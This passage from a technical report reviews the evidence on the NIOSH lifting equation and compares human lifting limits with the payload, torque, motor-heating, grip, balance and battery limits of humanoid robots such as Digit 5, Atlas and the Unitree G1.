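| Up to 1 | 93 | 1.43 (0.76–2.68) | 1.08 (0.54–2.17) |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 143 | 1.82 (1.05–3.21) | 1.22 (0.65–2.32) |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 236 | 2.32 (1.41–3.9) | 1.88 (1.07–3.36) |
| Above 3 | 88 | 1.47 (0.78–2.77) | 1.36 (0.68–2.72) |

The adjusted figures cover 606 workers because one company's data were incomplete. After adjustment, only the group between 2 and 3 differs clearly from people who don't lift.

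The drop above 3 is awkward because the equation implies that the danger should be greatest there. The 1999 study also found this drop. Waters and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that stronger people take the heaviest jobs and those who get hurt leave. In support, they note that workers in the highest group had averaged 7.8 years in their current job, compared with 4.7 years in the lowest lifting group. The explanation is plausible, since the study left out anyone with less than a year in the job. But the researchers had no data on who had quit, and the people who didn't lift had stayed longest, at an average of 9.1 years.

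Job satisfaction is another complication. Workers who were not at all satisfied had 5.9 times the odds of back pain of those who were very satisfied, a higher odds ratio than for any level of the lifting index. Unhappy workers may be more likely to report pain, or pain may make people unhappy at work, and a cross-sectional study can't show which. If pain causes the unhappiness, adjusting for satisfaction hides some of the real effect of lifting, and the unadjusted odds ratios are the better guide.

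Studies that follow workers over time avoid part of this problem. In a later paper also called *Efficacy of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation to Predict Risk*, Lu, Waters and colleagues followed workers at a clothes-dryer factory who had not had back pain in the previous year. Because these workers rotated between tasks, the researchers used a composite index, which combines the strain of several kinds of lift. A year later, 32% of the 78 workers in the analysis had developed back pain. The odds for workers with a composite index above 2 were 5.1 times those for workers at 1 or below when the researchers used each person's average index, and 6.5 times when they used the highest.

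Those ratios are large, but the intervals around them run from 1.1 to 24.5 and from 1.4 to 29.7, so the study supports a link without giving much idea of its size. More than a quarter of the eligible workers also dropped out, and the researchers filled in 36% of the lifting data from colleagues in the same jobs.

The strongest evidence against the index comes from Britain. HSE's *Prospective evaluation of the 1991 NIOSH Lifting Equation*, which followed 515 industrial workers for 18 months, found no relationship between the composite index and either back pain or time off work because of it. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly a problem arises at different levels of exposure, was 1.0, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.1. The best predictor of back pain was previous back pain. The researchers, whose views were not necessarily HSE's own, concluded that the index was "not useful" for assessing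 this risk.

That result is hard to dismiss because the study was much larger than the one at the dryer factory and its interval was narrow. Time off work can depend on sick pay and a person's finances as well as on pain, but the study found no link with reports of pain either.

Garg, Boda and colleagues (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *The NIOSH Lifting Equation and Low-Back Pain, Part 1*. They used BackWorks, another project that followed industrial workers over time, and according to Lu and colleagues, they found that back pain became more common as the composite index rose. A companion analysis followed 258 workers for up to four and a half years and found that a higher index also predicted seeking medical care for back pain, though it included only 24 such cases. Waters and Garg both helped create the equation, which doesn't make their findings wrong but does make the British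 result more important as an outside check.

NIOSH now considers the validity of its lifting equation largely settled. In the foreword to the 2021 edition of the manual, the NIOSH director calls the lifting index "a valid and practical tool" for most two-handed lifting, but the introduction still includes the 1994 statement that the equation "has not been fully validated".

The evidence supports using the index to decide which jobs to fix first, particularly those above 2. The evidence that danger begins at 1 is much weaker, and Waters and colleagues were unsure about that boundary. An index of 5.4 does not mean 5.4 times the risk. The tote job would also be outside the range of the 1999 study, where the highest index was 4.6.

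### What the equation leaves out

The equation covers one person lifting with two hands, on a firm floor, in a comfortable room. According to the manual by Waters and colleagues, it does not apply to:

- lifting with one hand, or while seated or kneeling
- lifting in a cramped space
- lifting for more than eight hours
- lifting while carrying, pushing or pulling
- unstable loads, such as a partly filled container of liquid
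- shoveling or moving wheelbarrows
- fast lifts, such as from floor to table in under about a second
- slippery floors
- temperatures well outside 19 to 26°C (66 to 79°F), or humidity well outside 35% to 50%

The equation still applies if a worker takes one or two steps with the load or holds it for a few seconds. But if carrying, pushing, walking and similar activities make up more than about 10% of the work, the manual advises measuring heart rate or energy use as well. The 1993 paper also excludes lifting people, so the 35-pound limit for lifting patients adapts the equation to a task it was not designed for.

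Many warehouse jobs break at least one of these conditions. Someone who unloads a truck trailer in summer may work in the heat, reach into tight gaps and carry boxes to a conveyor. The equation would probably understate the risk of this work, as with the ambulance service's stair test.

Some real jobs also fall outside the formula's range in ways not on the list. In the 1999 study, workers in 30% of the jobs reached farther than 63 cm, where the recommended limit is zero and the index becomes infinite. Waters and colleagues entered the maximum permitted distance instead, because they could not otherwise have compared those jobs. They also did so because the workers were leaning over one foot, which brought them closer to the load than the measured distance.

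The equation also has no multiplier for unexpected events, so it assumes that the box weighs what the worker expects and that the worker doesn't slip. It also assumes that lowering a load is as risky as lifting it, which may be wrong if workers drop boxes the last few centimeters instead of setting them down.

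## How robot makers use the human figure as a payload target

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, the latest version of its two-legged robot, on September 15, 2026. It can lift 50 pounds, up from about 35 for the previous version, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). At least one report on the launch said that this matches OSHA's lifting recommendation. The 50-pound figure does match the advice on OSHA's *Heavy Lifting* page, but that doesn't show that Agility chose it because of OSHA's advice.

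The version of Digit that Agility launched in January 2020 could carry up to 40 pounds, according to The Robot Report. By the time Johnson spoke to McKinsey, the payload had fallen to about 35 pounds, and Johnson expected the next generation to lift about double that. If Johnson meant Digit 5, the target later fell from roughly 70 pounds to 50. Agility may have found 70 pounds too difficult or decided that 50 was enough.

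Customers probably influenced the choice of payload. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said the company designed the robot "around customer needs" (Claims Journal). Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*, found from securities filings that a single customer agreement accounts for much of that. That customer's boxes could therefore have strongly influenced the payload, though this is a guess.

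Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall (5 feet 11 inches) and weighs 129 kg (284 pounds). It can work at heights of up to 2.2 m, compared with 1.68 m for Digit 4, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Digit 4's knees bent backward. Agility gave Digit 5 legs that look more like a person's, partly to help it lift heavy objects from low positions, according to *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), from MoveTheNeedle.news.

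The robot that Johnson described to McKinsey weighed about 160 pounds. Digit 5 is about 124 pounds heavier but lifts only 15 pounds more, so its payload is about 18% of its own weight, down from about 22%. Some of the extra weight presumably comes from changes that have little to do with payload, such as the greater working height.

Customers cannot yet buy the robot these specifications describe. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the first units would reach customers in December 2026. A month later, Agility scheduled early access for the first half of 2027 and general sales for the end of that year. The orders depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications, so missing the payload target could cost Agility money.

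### Payloads of other robots

Other makers' payloads fall in the same general range, but few are exactly 50 pounds. The payloads for Apollo, Figure 03 and Optimus were announced with those designs, and later versions may differ.

| Robot | Maker | Payload | Peak or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 (2026) | Agility Robotics | 22.7 kg (50 lb) | Repeated lifting, no duration given |
| Atlas (2026) | Boston Dynamics | 50 kg (110 lb) | Peak ("instant") |
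| | | 30 kg (66 lb) | Continuous ("sustained") |
| Apollo (2023) | Apptronik | 25 kg (55 lb) | Not labeled |
| Figure 03 (2025) | Figure | 20 kg (44 lb) | Not labeled |
| Optimus (2021 concept) | Tesla | 20 kg (45 lb) carried, 68 kg (150 lb) in a deadlift | Not labeled |
| Stretch | Boston Dynamics | 23 kg (50 lb) | Not labeled |

None of these specifications cites a human lifting limit, and several of the numbers are round. Apollo's 25 kg equals the reference mass in ISO 11228-1, but it is also an obvious number for an engineer to pick. Digit 5's 22.7 kg is 50 pounds converted to kilograms. Agility seems more likely to have chosen 50 pounds as a familiar round number than to have started from the NIOSH equation, which would more likely have led to 23 kg, or 51 pounds.

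Some robots are designed to lift more than the human figure. Atlas has a continuous payload 7 kg above the NIOSH load constant and a peak payload more than twice the constant. In 2021, Tesla gave a third payload figure for its robot, 10 pounds with its arms extended, which was less than a quarter of what it could carry. Most payload figures don't specify posture.

### The case for matching people

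The main argument for a human-sized payload is that employers have already arranged their workplaces around people. Johnson told McKinsey that "the world is built for humans" and gave the example of a robot that has to walk down narrow aisles to stock shelves. Agility Robotics likewise tells customers that, because of Digit's human form, industrial sites "don't have to be redesigned". An employer that buys a conventional robot arm may have to move shelves, install fences and change containers. If a robot fits the existing aisles and lifts the existing containers, the employer avoids most of that expense.

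The same argument applies to weight. Employers and shippers have long tried to keep hand-carried loads to around 50 pounds. For example, Amazon limits the weight of incoming boxes, and UPS and FedEx charge extra for packages over 50 pounds. These rules should leave many loads just below the threshold and far fewer above it. Raising a robot's payload from 35 to 50 pounds would then let it do many more tasks, while raising it from 50 to 65 would add few.

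Robot makers also have a commercial reason to cover nearly all of a job instead of most of it. Ticong reports Diez as saying that some customers want one robot to cover three shifts. If one box in 20 is too heavy for the robot, someone has to stay nearby to lift it, and the employer saves much less than 95% of the labor.

The payload would also need some margin, because an arm's rated load includes the gripper. A rating of exactly 50 pounds would not be enough to lift the 50-pound bags in which suppliers commonly sell goods such as flour and animal feed. A maker that wants to cover "everything up to 50 pounds" needs to rate the robot above 50 pounds or state clearly that the figure excludes the gripper.

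### What the loads weigh

The available figures suggest that most parcels weigh much less than 50 pounds. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2013 that 86% of the items the company delivered weighed five pounds or less. That figure is old, and it excludes boxes arriving at a warehouse, which can hold dozens of such items and weigh far more. But for a robot that sorts outgoing parcels, gripping odd shapes quickly probably matters more than another 15 pounds of payload.

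Digit 4 and its predecessors have done factory and warehouse work without a 50-pound payload. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. Amazon tested it on empty totes in 2023. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, it has moved more than 100,000 totes from mobile robots to conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

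Agility needs the higher figure mainly for jobs that Digit doesn't do yet. Its plans for Digit 5 include unloading pallets, loading machines and stacking outgoing pallets. Goods on pallets usually come in full cases, and a factory may have small but heavy metal parts. A robot that can lift 50 pounds could probably do much more of this work than one that can lift only 35. But few employers publish the weights of the cases and totes their workers handle, so the claim that a robot with a 50-pound limit can take over "most" manual lifting remains largely untested.

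A buyer could test a payload target fairly easily at a single site by weighing every load over a few typical weeks and working out what share of the lifts, and of the working time, involves loads below the robot's payload. The share of loads alone could be misleading. A site where 95% of boxes weigh under 50 pounds might still need a person at every station if the heavy boxes arrive at random, but not if they all arrive on one truck.

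### One ideal lift and a full day of work

The argument is weakest where it treats a limit on human lifting as a description of human work. The 23 kg load constant applies only to an occasional lift under ideal conditions, whereas a robot with a 50-pound payload might lift that weight hundreds of times an hour, from the floor, at arm's length. Depending on the job, the robot could do much more than the equation recommends for a person, or much less than people do in practice.

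In the earlier example, a worker moves totes to a conveyor four times a minute, and the equation gives a recommended limit of 4.2 kg per tote. At that limit, the worker would make 1,920 lifts and move about 8 tonnes in an eight-hour shift. If Digit 5 could keep the same pace with full 22.7 kg totes for the 20 hours a day that Agility is aiming for, it would make 4,800 lifts and move about 109 tonnes a day, more than 13 times as much. A robot that matched the 50-pound figure in this way would far exceed the recommended workload for one person.

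It is unclear whether the robot could do this. Agility aims for 90 minutes of work on each nine-minute charge, which would allow almost 22 hours of work a day if the robot stopped only to charge. But battery life usually depends on the load. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas runs for only half as long when lifting heavy loads. If Digit 5 behaved similarly, it could work for about 20 hours a day, even with no other interruptions.

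The NIOSH equation allows no lifting when the hands are above 175 cm. Digit 4's maximum working height was just below that limit, but Digit 5 can work 45 cm above it. No human limit corresponds to a 50-pound lift at that height. Digit 5's payload and height are also given as separate figures, which don't establish that it can lift its full payload to its maximum height.

When Boston Dynamics introduced Stretch in 2021, it said the robot could move up to 800 cases an hour, or about 13 a minute. For a person working at that pace for a full shift, the frequency multiplier in the NIOSH lifting equation is zero, which makes the recommended weight zero too. Stretch's 50-pound payload resembles a human lifting limit, but a person could not safely lift that weight at that pace for a full shift.

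Robots can also lift less than people do. The load constant is a protective limit, not a measure of strength, and many workers lift more than 51 pounds from time to time. Someone has to load the heaviest packages that UPS and FedEx accept, for example. If a warehouse buys robots that can lift only 50 pounds, people will still do the heavier lifts, which exceed the NIOSH limit even under ideal conditions. An employer who mainly wants to protect workers' backs would give robots those lifts first. For that employer, a payload of 75 or 100 pounds might be worth more than the small number of additional boxes the robot could lift would suggest.

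A robot can lift as much as a worker and still move fewer loads. Digit has moved 100,000 totes in Georgia, where GXO began testing it in late 2023. A worker lifting four totes a minute for eight hours a day would move that many in about 52 shifts. The total is a poor measure of productivity, because the robot's speed can't be calculated without knowing how many robots worked and for how long. Diez gave a better indication of speed in another remark that Ticong reports, saying that at Schaeffler, Digit can deliver parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them. A faster robot would therefore not benefit the employer on that job.

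Robots need a 50-pound payload partly because many workplaces give people loads that are too heavy for the way they have to lift them, so it is ironic to describe such loads as sized for people. Waters and colleagues suggested in 1999 that employers might cap loads at 25 pounds, and Digit 4 could already lift more than that. A robot that can handle 50 pounds can do the job as employers run it, which may be what customers want, but NIOSH would not recommend the same job to a person.

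A more useful target would state the whole task, such as lifting 22.7 kg from 30 cm above the floor, at a reach of 40 cm, four times a minute for 20 hours. The NIOSH equation uses most of these measurements as inputs. Its multipliers describe human bodies and don't apply to machines, but its inputs are a good checklist for writing a robot specification.

### Building an arm from measured human strength

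*RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm from KAIST, a South Korean university, with targets taken directly from published measurements of human strength, speed and endurance. The KAIST team wanted to know what a strong person can do, so it based the strength and speed targets on the average for men plus one standard deviation, a level that only about 16% of men would exceed. The NIOSH committee instead chose a weight that 75% of women would accept, because it wanted to know what most people can lift without getting hurt.

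The shoulder target shows how the method works. In a study of young South African men, the torque, or turning force, that they could produce when extending the shoulder averaged 1.23 newton-meters per kilogram of body weight, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For an 80 kg man one standard deviation above average, this gives:

(1.23 + 0.21) × 80 = 115.2 newton-meters

Holding a straight arm out horizontally takes 12.8 newton-meters, because the arm itself weighs about 4 kg. The remaining torque acts on a hand 0.792 m from the shoulder:

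(115.2 − 12.8)/0.792 ≈ 129 newtons

Kim and colleagues set force targets for seven movements of a robot arm, and the finished arm beat six of them. For one shoulder movement, the target was about the weight of 13 kg, and the arm produced 287 newtons, more than twice as much. It missed only the wrist-bending target, by less than half a newton.

The KAIST arm's design also accounts for posture. People doing heavy work keep their arms bent and their loads close, which shortens the lever on the shoulder, but they straighten their arms to throw. The robot's elbow therefore has a linkage that gives more torque when bent and more speed when straight. Designers usually require a set force throughout an arm's range, which can mean larger motors for positions in which a person would never lift anything heavy. The KAIST arm weighs 8.9 kg, compared with an estimated 12.3 kg for a human arm and the muscles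 that drive it, not counting the hand.

In the peak test, a single arm repeatedly moved a 20 kg load for 60 seconds. In the continuous test, each of two arms moved 5 kg for 25 minutes, passing through the hardest position for every joint without overheating. The peak payload is four times the continuous one. The ratio is about two for two other arms in the paper's comparison table, which lists peak and continuous payloads of 15 kg and 7 kg for an arm from the Italian Institute of Technology, and 12 kg and 6 kg for DynaArm, a commercial product.

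Two KAIST arms together would have a peak payload of 40 kg, far above the NIOSH load constant, but a continuous payload of 10 kg, less than half of it. A maker could therefore describe the pair as stronger or weaker than a person, depending on which payload it used. Also, 25 minutes is still much shorter than a work shift.

Kim and colleagues also compared endurance. For people, they used a classic curve by the German researcher Walter Rohmert, which gives the longest time a person can hold a load at different fractions of their strength. Below about 15%, the curve sets no time limit. For the robot, they used a model of how its motors heat up, fitted to measurements. The robot's joints could outlast the human curve at nearly every load, though this is a well-founded prediction more than a record of long use. The human times may also be longer than people should safely hold a load.

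The method improves on using a single weight because it produces a separate target for each joint and movement. But it covers only the arm, and the KAIST team has not yet mounted the arm on a complete humanoid. Human lifting limits exist mainly to protect the lower back, which has no counterpart in these tests. A full robot would also need a waist and legs that could support whatever its arms could hold.

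### Shaping a robot to spare its partner's back

A third use of human data is to design a robot that reduces the strain on a person lifting a load with it. Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues (2026) set out to do this with the humanoid ergoCub in *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization*. The Italian Institute of Technology developed ergoCub with INAIL, Italy's national insurer for workplace accidents.

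The researchers started with the existing iCub3 robot and built a computer model of a person and a robot holding the same load at several heights. They then searched for limb lengths that would reduce the effort at both partners' joints and raise the robot's center of mass to help it walk. One solution covered heights from 0.8 to 1.2 m, and another went up to 1.5 m. They chose the second because it reduced back strain more at every height except the lowest. The new robot is about 25 cm taller than iCub3 but only about 4 kg heavier, at 56.7 kg.

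Next, a person moved a load up and down, with and without the real robot's help. Wearable sensors tracked the person's movements, and software estimated the torque at the base of the lower back, where the NIOSH committee set its compression limit. The robot followed the person's hands to within about 1 cm on average, and a screen on its head showed a facial expression that changed with the strain.

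| Added load | Peak back torque alone (N·m) | With ergoCub (N·m) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 24.88 | 43% |
| 1 kg | 50.66 | 25.77 | 49% |
| 2 kg | 44.88 | 31.82 | 29% |

The reductions are large, but only one person did the lifting, and the loads were a tiny fraction of what warehouse workers handle. Without the robot, the peak torque was lower for 2 kg than for 1 kg, so differences in how the person moved must have outweighed the extra kilogram. The robot also cut the torque by 43% when there was no added load, so much of the benefit may have come from a change in posture or from the robot supporting part of the weight of the person's arms.

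Comparing working alone with working with ergoCub cannot show how much the limb lengths helped, since a robot of another shape might have reduced the strain too. The computer model offers more direct evidence because it compares the new proportions with those of iCub3. Sartore and colleagues caution that their measure captures strain at a given moment, which may not match how tired or comfortable a person feels.

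Still, ergoCub's design uses human data for something close to its original purpose, because a person shares the lifting and the design aims to reduce the strain on that person's back. The robot's payload is only 6 kg, however, and half of a 50-pound tote weighs more than 11 kg.

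## What limits how much a robot can lift

A robot's joints, motors, hands, feet and battery all limit what it can lift. The lowest of these limits sets the payload, and which one is lowest depends on the job. For example, a weak joint may rule out a single heavy lift, while overheating may stop a robot after hours of lighter lifts.

### Joint torque

A load held away from a joint tends to turn the joint, and a motor has to resist with an equal torque, or moment:

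moment = mass × g × horizontal distance

Here g is the strength of gravity, 9.81 newtons per kilogram. For a 22.7 kg (50-pound) tote:

- at 0.4 m: 22.7 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 89 newton-meters (N·m)
- at 0.6 m: 22.7 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 134 N·m

Moving a tote from 40 cm to 60 cm away from a joint increases the torque needed to hold it by half. A joint with a fixed maximum torque can therefore hold only half as much weight at twice the distance. The NIOSH horizontal multiplier, 25/H, follows the same inverse relationship with distance because the human back also works against a lever.

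The NIOSH limit stops rising once the load is within 25 cm and drops to zero beyond 63 cm. A robot joint has no such cutoffs, so the weight it can hold keeps rising as the load moves closer and falls gradually as the load moves away. NIOSH also measures horizontal distance only from the ankles, whereas an engineer has to check the load's distance from every joint. Two arms can split the tote's 89 N·m between their shoulders, but a robot's waist has to bear all of it.

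The formula accounts only for holding the load still. The joints must also support the arm itself, and the KAIST arm described earlier weighs more than its continuous payload. Accelerating the load upward at 2 meters per second squared at the start of a lift adds about 20% to the torque needed to hold it still.

### Motor heating

A motor makes torque by drawing current, and the current heats its windings. The heat grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A motor can hold a heavy load for a minute because its windings take time to warm up. To hold a load for an hour, the motor has to lose heat as fast as it produces it.

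The motor units in the KAIST arm's shoulder show the difference. Each can produce 180 N·m for 26 seconds, but only 56 N·m for 30 minutes. For short overloads, Kim and colleagues use a simple rule:

torque² × time = constant

By this rule, a unit could hold 90 N·m for 104 seconds, which is half the torque for four times as long. At 56 N·m the rule would allow only about four and a half minutes, but the unit lasts much longer because the heat has time to spread into the arm and escape to the air.

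Reach also affects how long an arm can hold a load. If two KAIST arms shared the 22.7 kg tote at 0.6 m from the shoulders, each shoulder would need 67 N·m for the tote alone. The joint that swings the arm forward can sustain about 64 N·m indefinitely, so it would eventually overheat. At 0.4 m, it would need only 45 N·m and could hold the tote all day. Other joints in the arm are weaker, so the arm's tested continuous payload is far lower than this calculation for one joint suggests.

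Most lifting is intermittent, and how much a joint heats up over a shift depends on the average of its squared torque. A joint that produces 100 N·m for 15 seconds of every minute, and nothing in between, heats up as much in the long run as one that produces a steady 50 N·m. The NIOSH frequency multiplier similarly lowers the recommended weight for human workers as lifts become more frequent. Its 15-minute averaging period happens to be close to the 14 to 20 minutes the KAIST joints take to get about two-thirds of the way to their final temperature.

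Heating limits motors much as fatigue limits people. Both can work hard briefly or gently for a long time. The KAIST joints can sustain 25% to 36% of their peak torque, compared with about 15% of maximum strength for people on Rohmert's curve.

A sensor can measure a motor's temperature directly, and the motor regains its full strength when it cools, whereas a night's rest may not repair a worker's back. Gears and motor insulation also wear out, but a technician can replace them.

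A robot's motors can sustain less torque in hotter surroundings. If a motor must stay below 80°C, moving it from a 20°C warehouse to a 35°C truck trailer cuts its permitted temperature rise from 60 degrees to 45. It can then shed only three-quarters as much heat, which lowers its continuous torque by about 13%.

A robot's gait can affect overheating more than the air temperature does. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, had a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, carry 5 kg at a walking speed of 1 meter per second. With an ordinary learned gait, it overheated after 19 minutes. The researchers then trained a new gait by penalizing movements that would eventually overheat the hottest motors. With this gait, the same model of robot walked for 174 minutes in a room 4 degrees warmer and stopped only because its battery ran out.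 Part of the gain came from walking on straighter legs, which reduces the torque at the knees.

The Go2 shuts down when any one of its 12 motors reaches about 86°C, so a gait that uses little energy overall can still cause a shutdown by overworking one joint. The two tests used the same payload and hardware, but the robot lasted nine times as long with different software. A manufacturer's software update may therefore change how long a robot can carry its rated load.

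A two-legged robot also needs to avoid a sudden shutdown, because it falls when its motors stop. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) describes a robot whose firmware shut it down when its motor electronics reached about 130°C. The racing team's software began slowing the robot at 120°C and commanded a stop at 127°C. A lifting robot needs a similar margin, with enough time to put down its load.

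### Grip

A robot that carries a carton by pressing on its sides relies on friction. Each of its two hands has to press with at least this force:

force = mass × g/(2 × friction coefficient)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot holding a 22.7 kg carton between its hands must press with about 223 newtons from each hand, which equals the carton's weight. At 0.3, it must press with 371 newtons. Pressing harder can crush the carton and heats the arm motors for as long as the robot holds on.

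In *KPI*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) met these problems with much lighter boxes. They used a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, and a shipping carton with slippery packing tape on its sides. The AI model GPT-6 Astra planned the task and chose the arm settings. When the model could set only a fixed stiffness, the arms pressed too hard on boxes of 1.85 kg and 3 kg and triggered motor errors. When it could set a force range, it chose 35 to 50 newtons for the 3 kg box, and the robot lifted it. At 50 newtons per hand, that box stays up only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.29.

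The researchers used only a 0.85 kg box for the full task of carrying, turning and squatting, to limit the risk of overheating. In the lifting tests, the robot had to hold the box for just three seconds.

The NIOSH equation lowers its recommended weight limit by at most 10% for a poor grip, because it assumes that a person can still hold the object. For a robot, a slippery surface can reduce the payload to zero. A robot has little need to squeeze a box that has handles or that it supports from underneath, so it may be able to lift a 50-pound tote by its handles but not a 50-pound carton by squeezing the sides.

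### Balance

A standing robot stays up without stepping only if its center of mass, combined with that of its load, remains above the area its feet cover. A load held in front moves the combined center forward by:

shift = load mass × distance/(robot mass + load mass)

For a robot as heavy as Digit 5, at 129 kg, holding 22.7 kg half a meter ahead of its own center of mass:

22.7 × 0.5/(129 + 22.7) ≈ 0.075 m, or 7.5 cm

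If the robot's center of mass starts 12 cm behind its toes, the tote shifts it forward by more than half that distance. For a 65 kg robot, the shift would be 12.9 cm, enough to tip it over. A heavy robot therefore has an advantage in lifting, though its weight also makes a fall more dangerous to people nearby.

Robots can lean back to balance a load held in front of them, as people do. If the load slips, the robot is left leaning back with nothing to balance it.

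The formula describes a robot standing still. A moving robot can also use the load to steady itself, much as a tightrope walker uses a pole. Song, Peng and Kim (2026), in *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass*, calculated how hard a push a robot holding different weights could withstand without moving its feet. Their robot, the ROBOTIS-OP3, is 51 cm tall and weighs 3.5 kg. With its feet side by side, its balance improved as the load increased to 1.2 kg, or 34% of its weight, and then got worse. With one foot half a foot-length ahead of the other, its balance was best with a 0.6 kg load.

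In a simpler two-joint model, foot length sets these limits when the load is light, and joint torque sets them when it is heavy. The table gives the fastest push the model could withstand and the heaviest load it could hold.

| Model | Fastest push (m/s) | Heaviest load (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Joints twice as strong | 0.46 | 5.5 |
| Feet twice as long | 0.81 | 2.8 |

Stronger motors almost doubled the payload but barely improved balance, while longer feet improved balance but barely raised the payload. A maker could therefore use bigger motors to raise a robot's payload without making it much harder to knock over.

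Song and colleagues also had the real robot stand up from a squat while holding a 0.6 kg object. A common rule for keeping robots upright is that the center of pressure under the feet must stay well inside the feet's edges. The robot fell when it used a lift planned by that rule, even though the plan never came near the rule's limit, but it succeeded with a lift planned using the new balance calculations. The test is good evidence that checking foot pressure alone is not enough, although the 34% figure may not apply to a full-size humanoid with different proportions.

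Larger robots can carry a lot when the load is well placed. In Liu, Lu and colleagues' *HEFT* (2026), a 65 kg humanoid called L7 walked and squatted with a 12 kg kettlebell in each hand while a person controlled it remotely. The 24 kg total is 37% of the robot's weight and slightly more than the NIOSH load constant. But kettlebells have excellent handles and hang at the robot's sides, where they hardly shift its center of mass. The same weight in a box held half a meter in front of the robot would shift the center of mass forward by 13.5 cm.

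Liu and colleagues point out that a robot's payload limit varies even within one motion, since it may be able to stand with a load that would topple it in a turn. To train L7, they split recorded human movements into five-second pieces and simulated each piece with 30 kg, reducing the load in 5 kg steps until the robot could finish. In separate simulated tests, the trained robot completed 90% of movements with 25 kg and 75% with 30 kg. A 10% failure rate would be far too high for a robot working near people, so a maker would have to set the payload well below the heaviest load the robot has carried.

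### Battery

The battery usually limits how long a robot can work more than how much it can lift at once. Raising a 22.7 kg tote by 70 cm takes about 156 joules, so four lifts a minute need an average of only about 10 watts of useful power. The humanoid in *Stay Seated* (2026) used 111 watts just to stand. At that rate, its 421-watt-hour battery would last about 3.8 hours even if the robot lifted nothing.

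Much of a robot's energy goes into holding a position, which does no mechanical work. In *X2-N* (2026), a robot with both legs and wheels drew 74 watts while standing still, but its joints did less than half a watt of mechanical work. Some of the rest powered the electronics, and some became heat in the motors. People also tire when they hold a box without moving it. A brake that locks a joint can hold a load without using the motor, but a robot that has to keep adjusting its balance can't lock all its joints.

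A bigger battery extends the working time, but the legs have to carry the extra weight. Swapping batteries, as Atlas does, avoids this, though the motors may still be hot when the new battery goes in.

### Several limits in one test

*HLO-AMP* (Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues, 2026) tested a Unitree G1 with boxes of increasing weight. The robot had to walk to a box, lift it with both arms, carry it and put it down. External cameras tracked the box's position, but the control software had no information about its weight. In three attempts at each weight, the robot succeeded every time with boxes of about 0.5, 2 and 5 kg, twice with 7 kg, and never with 8 kg.

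During a 7 kg test, three joints exceeded their rated torque:

| Joint | Peak torque (N·m) | Rated limit (N·m) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waist, bending forward | 58.1 | 50 | 116.2% |
| Right ankle | 57.1 | 50 | 114.2% |
| Left elbow | 26.8 | 25 | 107.3% |

The waist and elbow peaked during the lift, and the ankle later, as the robot steadied the extra weight while carrying it. The left ankle and right elbow came within 3% of their limits, and both shoulders and the left hip were above 80% of theirs.

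A joint's rating is the maximum torque its designers intend it to produce, and a motor can often exceed it briefly without breaking the joint. But at 116% of its rating, the waist motor produces about 35% more heat than at its rating, and the extra load also strains the gears. Sleiman and colleagues warn that sustained work above the ratings leads to thermal shutdown. Some of the 8 kg attempts ended that way, and in others the team stopped the robot first.

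Holding a 7 kg box 0.4 m in front of the waist takes only about 27 N·m of torque, so much of the 58 N·m at the waist probably came from the robot's own upper body as it bent over. A worker's trunk adds to the strain of a low lift in the same way.

With the heavy boxes, the robot most often failed by losing its grip rather than its balance. Even in the successful 7 kg attempts, it needed several tries to secure the box and dropped it a few times on the way. A maker could truthfully claim that this robot can lift 7 kg, or even 8 kg, since it got the 8 kg box off the ground, but neither weight would be a sensible working payload. The torques come from a single run, so another 7 kg lift might load the joints differently.

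Training also affected the result. In simulations with boxes of 4 kg or more, the robot succeeded in 70.5% of attempts, compared with 19.7% when it used a movement controller that had never trained with a box.

Unitree's stated payload for the G1's EDU version is 3 kg per arm, according to *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026). The robot had to move a box that would have put 7.45 kg on each arm if lifted, so it rocked the box from corner to corner while the floor carried the weight. Employers have long protected workers similarly by having them slide or roll heavy objects.

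### Human and machine factors compared

Most of the NIOSH multipliers have some counterpart in a robot, but the reasons behind them differ.

| NIOSH multiplier | Nearest machine limit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance (HM) | Joint torque and balance | No standard cutoffs at 25 and 63 cm |
| Vertical height (VM) | Torque in bent or raised postures, and reach | The best height depends on the design |
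| Distance traveled (DM) | Energy and time per lift | Little effect on the weight of a single lift |
| Asymmetry (AM) | None for an arm on a turning base; sideways balance for a humanoid | Twisting causes no back injury |
| Frequency (FM) | Motor heating and battery charge | Heat depends on torque squared, and the motor recovers by cooling |
| Coupling (CM) | Grip force and friction | A poor grip can make the lift impossible |

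The lowest of a robot's limits often determines how much it can lift. If the hands can't hold a carton, for example, cooler motors won't help. An engineer therefore could not simply replace the human multipliers with machine ones and multiply them together. Other limits interact, since a longer reach raises torque, heats the motors and makes the robot less stable. Testing the whole task is safer than calculating from separate ratings.

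*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) proposes measuring each joint's torque at the angles and speeds a task requires, after the motor has warmed up at the task's normal pace. This would prevent makers from quoting a torque the joint reaches only when cold or in an unusual position. Makers would also report how long the joint can work before its output drops. However, the paper works through the method only for an invented robot, and joint tests alone would miss a weak grip.

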